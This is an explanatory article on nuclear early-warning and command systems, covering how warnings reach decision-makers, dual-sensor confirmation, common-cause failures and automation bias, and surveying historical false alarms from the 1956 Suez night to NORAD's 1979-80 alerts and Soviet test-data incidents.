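# Hidden interactions and misplaced trust in automated nuclear warning and command systems

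## How nuclear warning works and how it can go wrong

Nuclear-armed states watch constantly for missile attack, using early-warning systems of satellites, radars, computers and command posts to detect and report one. In the United States, the early-warning system is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. Some estimates put American NC3 at about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a Russian system of similar size and age, a simpler and newer one in China, and centralised ones in India and Pakistan, where having few command hubs raises concern that a single failure could do great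 damage.

Since the 1950s, early-warning systems have produced a number of false alarms, or reports of an attack when there is none. No false alarm has led anyone to fire a nuclear weapon. How a false signal arises and how far it spreads depend on engineering and organisation. Whether people believe it depends on their training, the political situation and what they know about the machine.

### From the sensor to the president

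Two commands shared most of the American work during the Cold War. NORAD, a joint command of the United States and Canada with its command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed whether an attack was under way. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. After an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater traced how a warning moved between the two commands in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

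Infrared sensors on satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compares it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then track the missile in flight. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, by the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987), reported that a satellite can register a launch within seconds and that processed data are available within minutes. It put the flight time of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from the Soviet Union to the United States at about 30 minutes, with radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detecting the missile within 15 minutes. The Air Force began deploying the present satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, in 2011, and the Space Force, a separate service since 2019, is working on their successors. The warning system still combines heat sensors with radar.

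Four command posts received the results: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newer coastal radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data directly to all four. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the result. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's report of a submarine attack against the sensor data, but for radar evidence of ICBMs he had only NORAD's analysis.

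Submarines shorten the timetable because they can fire from close to the coast. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole warning system might work for only a short time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide in the White House, to report a submarine missile launch off Oregon. It was a false alarm, caused by a radar that had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In a message that appears in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

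An attack by ICBMs alone leaves more time. A RAND report from 1975, posted by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles, the mainstay of the American land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Subtracting those seven minutes and another 15 for the radars to report from a 30-minute flight leaves about eight minutes for the conferences, the briefing and the decision. This calculation is rough and combines figures from different decades, but the result is close to the estimate of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a critic of the system, who in The Japan Times (2017) gave the president ten minutes at most. A president could have more time by deciding on satellite data alone, but would then have no radar confirmation of the attack.

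Officials have disagreed about such intervals from the beginning. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that 15 minutes' warning was enough to assess the data, convene the president and his advisers, send the order and launch a large part of the force. But a witness recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president.

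### Three levels of conference

When a sensor reported a possible threat, officers at the four command posts opened a telephone conference. There were three kinds of conference, each involving more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Participants and purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts evaluate the sensor data | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats to North America |
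| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judge the threat and order first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | None, then or earlier |

The numbers in the top row are large because the satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also pick up similar heat from other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Operators also called routine conferences when they moved or reconfigured a sensor. Faulty equipment produced false data much less often. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such events before June 1980, so this estimate is less reliable than the conference counts.

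One of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training, and the computed area of possible impact for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum held by the National Security Archive, SAC changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll at about the time the conference opened. Five minutes later the officers established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, and they closed the conference. Every sensor had worked, but the estimate of where the missiles were going had been wrong for a few minutes.

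The rules have since changed in form. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which now directs the nuclear forces. Later rules may have replaced this instruction, which includes conferences named "National Event" and "National Threat". It divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from background noise), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification. Operators can adjust how many mistaken reports each stage lets through, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

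Setting that adjustment means deciding which mistake is worse. Commanders in a war theatre, who face short-range missiles with very short flight times, prefer early reports even if more of them are false, because the usual response is to take cover. A warning of an attack on North America must be both timely and unambiguous, and these requirements conflict while the evidence is still coming in.

### Launch on warning

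Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor data alone, before any attacking warhead has exploded. Many officials call this "launch under attack", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms the same way during the Cold War. Other writers use "launch under attack" only for a launch after stronger confirmation. The alternative, riding out the attack, means absorbing the first strike and retaliating with whatever survives.

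The case for a quick launch rests on the vulnerability of missile silos. Their positions are fixed and known, and from the 1960s onwards missiles became accurate enough to threaten them. If the defender launches in time, the attacking warheads hit empty silos. Harold Brown, later defense secretary under President Carter, argued in 1970 that this possibility would make attacking the American silos relatively risky and unattractive. On that view, the option to launch quickly can deter an attack without ever being used.

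A government that launches on warning relies on sensors and a computer's account of events thousands of kilometres away, whereas one that rides out an attack responds to actual explosions. Commanders can recall a bomber, but Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that a president cannot countermand a missile launch order after a false alarm. Around 1960, planners at the National Security Council judged it essential not to launch "irrecallable" missiles on a false warning, and they doubted that the coming radars could give high confidence in a warning.

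Odom held the same view in 1979 and advised his superiors to remove the launch-on-warning option from the war plan because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American ICBMs were under attack. The option remained in the plan. Under President Reagan's directive on the subject, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but Soviet planners were to remain uncertain about the American response.

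How far the United States depends on a quick launch in practice is still disputed. Blair testified to Congress in the 1980s that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever the declared policy, and he recalled rehearsing it about a hundred times as a launch officer. Defenders of the present arrangements, as summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations, reply that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning and that enough American forces would survive a first strike. These positions are compatible, because Blair was describing equipment, plans and drill, while the defenders are describing a president's freedom to wait. A false alarm would become a catastrophe only if the president, under the pressure of those plans, did not wait. Nobody has observed a president in that position, so estimates of the danger rest on judgement.

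### Independent confirmation

The main technical safeguard against a mistaken launch is the rule that a second sensor, working on a different physical principle, must support a warning. The American military calls this "dual phenomenology". Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but radar will show no missile in flight. Infrared sensors can likewise rule out a radar echo from a satellite or the moon, because neither gives off the heat of a launch.

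The rule reduces false alarms because the probabilities of independent errors multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that in any hour the satellites have a one in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack and the radars have the same chance. If the errors are independent, both occur in the same hour once in a million hours. Now suppose that a shared fault, say in a computer that handles both streams of data, misleads both once in 10,000 hours. The chance of a false double report rises about a hundredfold, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault, so improving the satellites or radars would hardly reduce it. Engineers call one fault that disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts a common-cause failure.

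Two sensors can therefore correct each other's mistakes about the physical world. They do not protect against an error introduced after their data have entered a shared computer or communications link. They also do not help when the missile is real but its purpose is harmless, as in March 1980, when a radar would have confirmed the satellite's report.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by an Air Force officer, explained that no significant action followed a satellite report until another source had verified it, except in cases of "early, substantial single-source evidence". The exception makes sense because an attack could begin by destroying the second source, but it means that the safeguard may not apply when the first sensor reports a very large attack. The physicist Richard Garwin went further and proposed a system that would launch about 50 missiles on the evidence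 of several infrared satellites, without radar. Borning objected that several sensors of one kind are not equivalent to two kinds of sensor. Garwin's missiles would fly unarmed until they received a further command, but Soviet radar operators would still see about 50 missiles coming towards them.

### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of why safeguards like these sometimes fail together. He compared hazardous technologies by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators often cannot observe directly, because the parts are close together, share a supply or serve two purposes. In a tightly coupled system, a process continues once it has begun, its steps must follow a fixed order,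 and there is little spare time or material to absorb a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but so loosely connected that a problem in one department rarely harms another. Perrow argued that occasional serious accidents are a normal consequence of the design of any system with both properties, even when everyone does the job competently.

His leading example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left valves in their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room went out when an electrical signal was sent to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. A reading on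 another instrument led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small and familiar, but together they formed a hidden interaction, an effect of one part of a system on another that its designers and operators had not foreseen.

Borning wrote that the same way of looking at accidents applies to nuclear command and control. He was particularly sceptical that backup equipment would solve the problem. Backups protect against the failure of a single component, but they also add components and connections that can fail. The first space shuttle carried four main flight computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program. A programmer's correction to an earlier timing fault left a one in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when the crew switched them on. This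 happened and delayed the launch. A single computer would not have needed synchronising. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, one fire in a tray of electrical cables disabled many backup safety systems because their cables ran through the same place, although the engineers' diagrams showed the systems as separate.

NORAD had a similar safety device. It continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Until the summer of 1980, each filler message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty component could therefore turn a line check into a false report of nuclear attack by changing a few digits, with no sensor involved, as happened in June 1980.

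How far such a fault spreads depends on how tightly the forces are coupled. Bracken observed in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that a conventional army survives because it is loosely coupled and can lose a unit and fight on. Nuclear forces are vulnerable to a sudden first strike, so their commanders react centrally and at once to small threats. Fighters take off, bomber crews start their engines and command aircraft leave the ground while officers are still checking the warning. Hart and Goldwater defended such steps as prudent, and they are prudent for bombers on a runway, which have only minutes to escape.

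Each side may observe the other's precautions. In April 1978 two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. SAC raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft, partly to let Moscow know that it had noticed, and the submarines soon withdrew. Bracken used the episode to argue that the two countries' forces had in some respects become one system, connected by each side's surveillance of the other. In 1978 this connection helped calm the situation. But during a severe crisis, with many units moving at once, each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

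Militaries also deliberately relax some safeguards in a crisis. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes describes, operators of the theatre warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may allow release by a single action. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, described a broader pattern in which the military's first concern in peacetime is to prevent any unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. As a crisis deepens, its attention shifts towards making sure that an authorised order will get through, and some of the peacetime safeguards against error weaken.

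None of this means that one broken part is likely to start a war. Bracken thought a single failure was much less likely to cause war than it had been 25 years earlier, because more complex systems contained more checks. He worried about several errors occurring close together during a political crisis. Perrow's theory gives reasons to expect accidents in systems of a certain kind, but not how often they will occur. A rival school holds that disciplined organisations can run such systems safely for very long periods. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons.

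### Belief and disbelief

Someone must still decide what a warning signal means. A warning display is an early form of decision-support system, software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation that the person may accept or reject. Hart and Goldwater found this reassuring because, they wrote, trained people evaluate the data at every step and only people can order a response. This is a safeguard to the extent that those people can tell a good warning from a bad one.

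Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, expects it to be strongest when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress, as is likely in a nuclear alert. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer with reports of an attack from other sources might wait because his own screen is blank. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output from the machine, as when an officer trusts a screen that shows missiles although other evidence contradicts it.

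The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output when it is accurate enough to use. Hart and Goldwater described a similar problem without using the term. After praising the controllers who had recognised false data in June 1980, they asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of erroneous data. A crew that has just seen false data on its screens has good reason to distrust them, but that distrust could be fatal if a real attack came in the next few minutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) similarly says that time pressure may lead a president to respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

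Both definitions depend on what accuracy "warrants", and this depends on more than the machine. Take a warning system that never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and an officer who hears the alarm should put the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 100 on a given day in a grave crisis, the officer should put it at about 91 per cent after the same alarm. These figures are invented too, but they show why the record of false alarms in quiet times is an uncertain guide to behaviour in a crisis. Borning expected officers to be less ready to attribute a warning to computer error in a period of great tension. They would have some reason for this, but about 9 per cent of alarms in the crisis example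 would still be false.

Separate data paths, error checks and a second kind of sensor all reduce the number of false alarms. Training, time and a habit of asking for other evidence affect how people respond to those that remain. Making false alarms rarer may also make the remaining ones harder to recognize, because an officer who has never encountered one has had little practice in doubting an alarm.

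## Early false alarms, 1956 to 1962

### Four reports in one night

Computers played little part in the earliest major false alarm. In early November 1956, British and French forces were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, while Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. TASS, the Soviet news agency, was reporting fears of a worldwide nuclear war. Moscow had sent London and Paris a strong warning, and late in the afternoon of 5 November the White House received a Soviet proposal for joint military action at Suez.

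That night, as Bracken recounts, four reports came in that seemed to belong together.

| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey, with the Turkish air force on alert | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing the Syrian president home from a visit to Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | The aircraft had suffered a mechanical failure |
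| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles, the way out of the Black Sea | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

People, not machines, connected the four events, and two of the reports appeared to support each other. Only Soviet MiGs could shoot down a high-flying Canberra, so the loss of one seemed to confirm that MiGs were over Syria in strength. Analysts had also long treated a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea as a sign of war, because enemies had trapped Russian ships there in both world wars. General Andrew Goodpaster, President Eisenhower's staff secretary, reportedly worried that the four reports could set NATO's war plan in motion. Under that plan, the alliance would have attacked the Soviet Union with its full nuclear force.

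The reports arrived together by chance, but Bracken argues that people took their timing as evidence that the events were related. He expected the problem to grow as warning and intelligence systems improved, because a network that watches more kinds of activity over a wider area will more often detect unrelated events at the same moment.

Each of the four sources described a different event in a different place, so their reports did not confirm one another. A true report about the fleet, for example, could not show that the report of jets over Turkey was false. Each new report therefore made the apparent pattern more convincing without testing any part of it.

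Bracken explains the mistake better than he shows that the night was dangerous. He acknowledges that the White House's reaction is not fully known, and he mentions no American order to prepare nuclear forces. He also does not say who worked out the innocent explanations, or how quickly. He calls the episode the first major example of worldwide electronic warning systems creating a momentum of their own, but only the swans were plainly a sensor error; the fleet and some of the MiGs were real. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay of the period in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that decisions, rather than accidents, cause wars, so governments must constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. By that reasoning, the misread reports of 1956 would have mattered most if someone had put the NATO plan into effect before the explanations arrived.

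### The moon over Thule

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the US Air Force hurried to build the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of very large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. The November 1957 requirement said the system should reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but according to Borning, nobody writing the specifications had thought about the moon.

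The first site, near Thule in north-west Greenland, reached initial operating status on 1 October 1960. Four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, swept two flat, fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7. A computer could estimate an object's trajectory from its position, course and speed. On 5 October the moon rose through the beams, and the equipment at NORAD's headquarters showed alarm level five, the highest at the time. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by the Air Defense Command historian Thomas Ray, gives the fullest account.

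A radar measures an object's distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. It sends pulses at regular intervals, and a simple radar times each echo from the most recent pulse. This works as long as every echo returns before the next pulse leaves. The Thule radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 km), and a pulse takes about 0.03 seconds to travel that far and back.

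A radar echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. For example, if a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds and a moon echo arrives after 2.57 seconds, the radar has sent 64 more pulses by then, the last of them 0.01 seconds earlier. If the radar times the echo from that last pulse, the echo seems to come from an object only 1,500 km away, a problem engineers call range ambiguity.

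The echo must also be strong enough to register. Its strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object a hundred times farther away returns only a hundred-millionth of the energy. The moon is large enough to offset this loss. Its disc covers about 9.5 trillion square metres, and even if the surface reflects only a few per cent of the pulse, the echo is roughly as strong as one from an object of several thousand square metres a hundred times closer. No missile is nearly that large.

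The moon causes this trouble mainly near moonrise or moonset, as it did on 5 October, because long-range search radars generally keep their beams low. That description of the beams comes from the CIA's *Moon Bounce Elint*, which covers how American intelligence officers used the same reflections to pick up signals from Soviet radars.

NORAD's staff doubted the alarm because no impact predictions followed it. Their displays were supposed to show where the missiles would land and how many minutes remained before the next impact. The radar also reported an object in the lower beam and then, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. An ICBM's whole flight takes about half an hour, so one could hardly have spent 20 minutes climbing between two beams 3.5 degrees apart. Ray wrote that NORAD personnel treated the report as a false alarm.

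They had other grounds for caution, because the installation that had produced the highest alarm was new and incomplete. The designers had intended a second kind of radar to follow suspicious objects and reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had removed it from the site's first stage. Builders began work on one at Thule that month and finished it in July 1961. Technicians were still correcting faults in NORAD's displays, and they did not complete the data links from Greenland until December 1960.

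### The "99.9 percent" certainty

Many accounts add that the system reported the attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Borning gave this figure in 1987, and the physicist David Wright repeated it in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Neither of the two accounts closest to the event gives a percentage. One is Ray's, which mentions only alarm level five. The other is *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's early-1960s profile of Brainerd Holmes, who managed the radar project. Someone may have translated the top alarm level into a probability, but that is a guess.

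Even if a screen did show 99.9 per cent, the number could not have been the probability of an attack. A computer can calculate how likely the causes its programmers listed, such as random noise or meteors, are to produce a certain set of echoes, but it cannot allow for a cause they left out. A very high figure would have meant only that the echoes were not noise or meteors, which was correct.

Retellings have exaggerated other details of the night. Time described bombers poised on runways and a "frantic flap" across the continent. In its account, the flap ended after Holmes, woken at home in New Jersey, worked out the cause from a description over the telephone. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that the radar showed dozens of missiles and that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Ray's history records the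 highest level of alarm on the equipment, which is different from a decision to put forces on maximum alert. The Union's report also notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States less believable. This is a sensible reason for doubt, but Ray does not mention it.

Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, reproduces a version in which aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles and fingers were "on buttons". This version calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", which was a communications network in Alaska, and that mistake makes the rest of the account hard to trust.

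Engineers soon kept lunar echoes out of the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles passing near the antennas and test equipment inside the station caused electrical interference, which NORAD's staff could discount fairly easily because it appeared in only one beam. Then satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms in both beams at Thule and at the Alaskan site, so the staff could no longer rely on that difference. In July 1961 the engineers installed a further modification, which, like the earlier correction, dealt with a cause that had already produced false alarms.

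### One switch, two silent lines

On 24 November 1961, a year after the moonrise false alarm, SAC headquarters lost contact with the radar station at Thule. An officer tried to ask NORAD what was wrong, but that line was dead too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officials thought both links were so unlikely to fail together that they feared an attack, and SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for take-off. An American bomber circling over Thule then contacted the station, and SAC called off the alert.

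Investigators found that a single AT&T telephone switch in Colorado had failed. The Air Force had built two routes from Thule, one using a submarine cable and the other using radio relays through Canada, but both ended at NORAD in Colorado Springs. AT&T had wrongly assured the government that its own circuits were redundant. The officers' reasoning would have been sound if the two lines had been independent, but this was a common-cause failure, and AT&T's assurance made an attack look more likely than it was.

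The bomber's radio contact with Thule did not depend on the switch, so it worked when the telephones had failed. The crew could also report whether the station was still there.

### The intruder at Duluth

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October the air division covering the Great Lakes put its fighters on five-minute alert and sent a third of them to other airfields, so that an attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The plan assumed these aircraft would be away for a few hours, but they stayed for up to a month, at bases with single telephone lines, poor lighting and, in some cases, no round-the-clock control tower.

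During the Cuban missile crisis, when guards were expecting sabotage, a guard at the air-defence control centre in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, and the alarm spread through the whole system. This happened at 0500 Greenwich time on 26 October 1962, late on the 25th in Minnesota. The Air Defense Command's own history, *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis October-December 1962*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, reports that investigators decided the intruder was a large animal, "probably a bear". It also records several other sabotage alerts during the crisis, all groundless.

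Accounts differ about what happened next. In the official history, an alarm horn sounded at Duluth and the fighter squadron there could not tell what the signal meant. The squadron ordered its waiting F-106 fighters to take off, then learned what the alarm meant and recalled them before any left the ground. The Air Force later changed the alarm system at Duluth.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argued that even well-run organisations cannot rule out serious accidents, and he placed the mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin. He said in an interview for Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that a wiring error at Volk set off the horn for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm, and the pilots started their engines. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the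 aircraft.

Both stories may be true. The Duluth squadron had moved some of its fighters to Volk on 23 October, and one sabotage alarm could have caused confusion at both airfields. The false start at Duluth is well documented, because the historians wrote soon after the crisis and drew on the fighter group's own record. The story of the race down the runway at Volk depends mainly on Sagan, but the historians' description of the spare airfields makes it plausible. Communications were poor and the Air Force was still looking for tower operators, so driving onto the runway may have been the quickest way to stop an aircraft.

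In either version, the hidden interaction was between the alarms. An intruder alarm sent pilots to their aircraft because they had heard the wrong horn or could not identify it. The crews also had good reason to act before checking what the alarm meant. The Air Force expected fighters on 15-minute alert to be in the air within that time if the missile radars gave a warning, but in an August inspection the Duluth group had needed 19 minutes just to get all its pilots into their seats. Pressure to respond faster made a mistaken take-off more likely.

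Many of the dispersed fighters carried nuclear weapons, but these were air-to-air rockets for destroying bombers, and the aircraft could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The incident was therefore further from starting a war than the title of NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* suggests. A more direct danger was that the fighter pilots, believing that war had begun, would fire on an American aircraft. On 23 October, SAC had dispersed its own bombers to airports in the region, including eight to Duluth, without warning the air-defence units. McMullen and colleagues noted that the region's controllers lacked some of the information on SAC's routes that they needed to let its bombers through safely. Firing on an American aircraft might have led to something worse, but only through further mistakes.

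### A missile aimed at Tampa

The large warning radars faced north, towards the route Soviet missiles would take, and could not watch Cuba. The Air Force improvised a southern warning network called Falling Leaves, which *The Limits of Safety* calls a "quick fix". It used a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, another in Texas and a third at Thomasville, Alabama. Technicians began converting the Alabama radar on 27 October with equipment taken from stations in Pennsylvania and Virginia.

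The crews soon had to interpret unfamiliar tracks. *The Role of the Morristown* (2012), which draws on Sagan's book, reports that the Moorestown operators almost misidentified an American test missile launched from Florida. *Falling Leaves (radar network)* reports that a Titan II missile from Cape Canaveral was detected on 26 October and that its path led safely out over the Atlantic. The operators were watching for launches from the same part of the world, which made a routine test harder to recognise.

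Shortly before nine in the morning on 28 October, Moorestown reported to NORAD that a nuclear attack was under way and that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. Tampa was a believable target because nearby MacDill Air Force Base housed the headquarters of a new combat command. NORAD alerted all its units, but nobody had taken further action when 9.02 passed without an explosion.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, citing Sagan, the operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the coincidence confused them into reporting an attack. Test data misled NORAD again in 1979. *Falling Leaves (radar network)* describes two alarms that day, one from the tape and a later one from a satellite over Georgia. The sources agree about the tape and the predicted impact near Tampa, but it is less certain whether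 a satellite contributed to the first alarm.

Two ordinary safeguards were missing. The first was a message from another organisation telling the operators when to expect a satellite. That organisation had been given other work for the crisis, and the message did not arrive. Moorestown still depended on these messages, whereas engineers had modified the radars in Greenland and Alaska in 1961 to stop satellites from causing false alarms. The second safeguard was overlapping coverage by other radars, which were not operating. The official history confirms this for Alabama, where technicians finished the conversion on 29 October and a crew took control before dawn on the 30th, two days too late to check the report.

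The crisis had created the need for a southern radar network, led the Air Force to use it before it was complete, and taken away a source of information the operators relied on. It had also led everyone to expect a missile from Cuba, which was what the tape showed the operators.

During the Thule alarm, NORAD's staff had doubted the warning because it lacked the expected impact predictions. The 28 October warning gave a a place and time of impact, and it was disproved when no explosion occurred in Tampa. This check is reliable, but a government can use it only if it is willing to wait and see whether the first warhead explodes.

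## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

By 1979 NORAD was assessing warnings with a new computer system called 427M. One part handled communications, another processed and displayed missile warnings, and a third tracked satellites. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress.

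The system was already in use but years behind schedule. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had directed NORAD to use the military's standard command computers. These were 1960s designs meant mainly for batch processing, which means running stored jobs one after another. NORAD used nearly a quarter of its software resources to make them handle data as it arrived. Its officers later told Senator Hart that they had also requested a separate computer for testing new software, but the request failed for lack of funds. They therefore ran their tests on the live missile-warning system.

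### Simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a test entered the live warning computers, which processed it as they would a real one. Screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously showed about 1,400 missiles approaching North America. According to an official report held by the National Security Archive, the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

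Nobody established exactly how the simulation crossed into the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual account, that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because the software was already testing the 427M computers when its output reached the regular warning display. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that a review board had spent four months on the problem and could not reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. If somebody had merely loaded the wrong tape, the board should have been able to repeat the mistake. Hartinger's letter, also at the National Security Archive, leaves open whether a person, a computer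 or both were at fault.

Accounts also differ about how long the alarm lasted. Borning wrote of a six-minute alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data went out for three minutes and that NORAD judged there was no attack eight minutes after the data first appeared. These figures may measure different things. The eight minutes matter most because the other commands had to act without NORAD's judgement during that time. A month earlier, after a report of a submarine launch, Odom had thought he had four or five minutes left.

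During those minutes, ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that bomber and missile forces went on "full alert" (Kimball 2019), and several other writers have described the day similarly. The Archive's account supports only precautionary steps at SAC. The State Department added to the confusion by telling NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no earlier alert.

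NORAD's officers told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the outset. Radar sites reported no missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that low tension with Moscow made people sceptical. The screens gave little reason for doubt, since the simulation was designed to show a plausible attack and every screen showed the same one. Their agreement was no evidence of a real attack, because the false data had entered the system before it split into separate lines for each command post, and only the sensors could provide an independent check.

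After the alarm, NORAD got the money for a separate test computer and built a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain for $16 million. Hart and Goldwater noted that approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in less than two months. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

Test data could enter the system at places the facility did not cover. A memorandum at the National Security Archive, probably from 1980, describes a test of the 427M system on 6 March. An operator in Colorado mistakenly told a satellite ground station in Australia to change a switch, and the station sent test data as real data. The test team recognised the error, and the alarm went no further than a missile display conference. A separate computer in Colorado Springs would have kept experimental software off the live machines, but it would not have prevented the switch error in Australia.

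### Test data in the Soviet Union

The same kind of mistake had happened in the Soviet warning system at least twice by then. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a case from 13 January 1978, when a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Far East. To demonstrate the equipment, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's in Moscow. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

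In March 1979 the system treated the trajectory of an American missile, which its operators used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led the Soviet command to begin its retaliatory launch procedure. Podvig takes both cases from a Russian history published in 2003 and warns that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so there may have been others.

At Moorestown in 1962, in the Soviet Far East in 1978 and in Colorado in 1979, people ran a simulation on equipment connected to the live warning network. This is useful because crews can practise on the displays they will use in a war and engineers can test software under real loads. But the network then needs a reliable way to distinguish simulated missiles from real ones. In the Soviet Far East, the commander at the radar knew the attack was simulated, but the officers who received the alarm did not. He could have prevented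 the confusion by telephoning them before he began.

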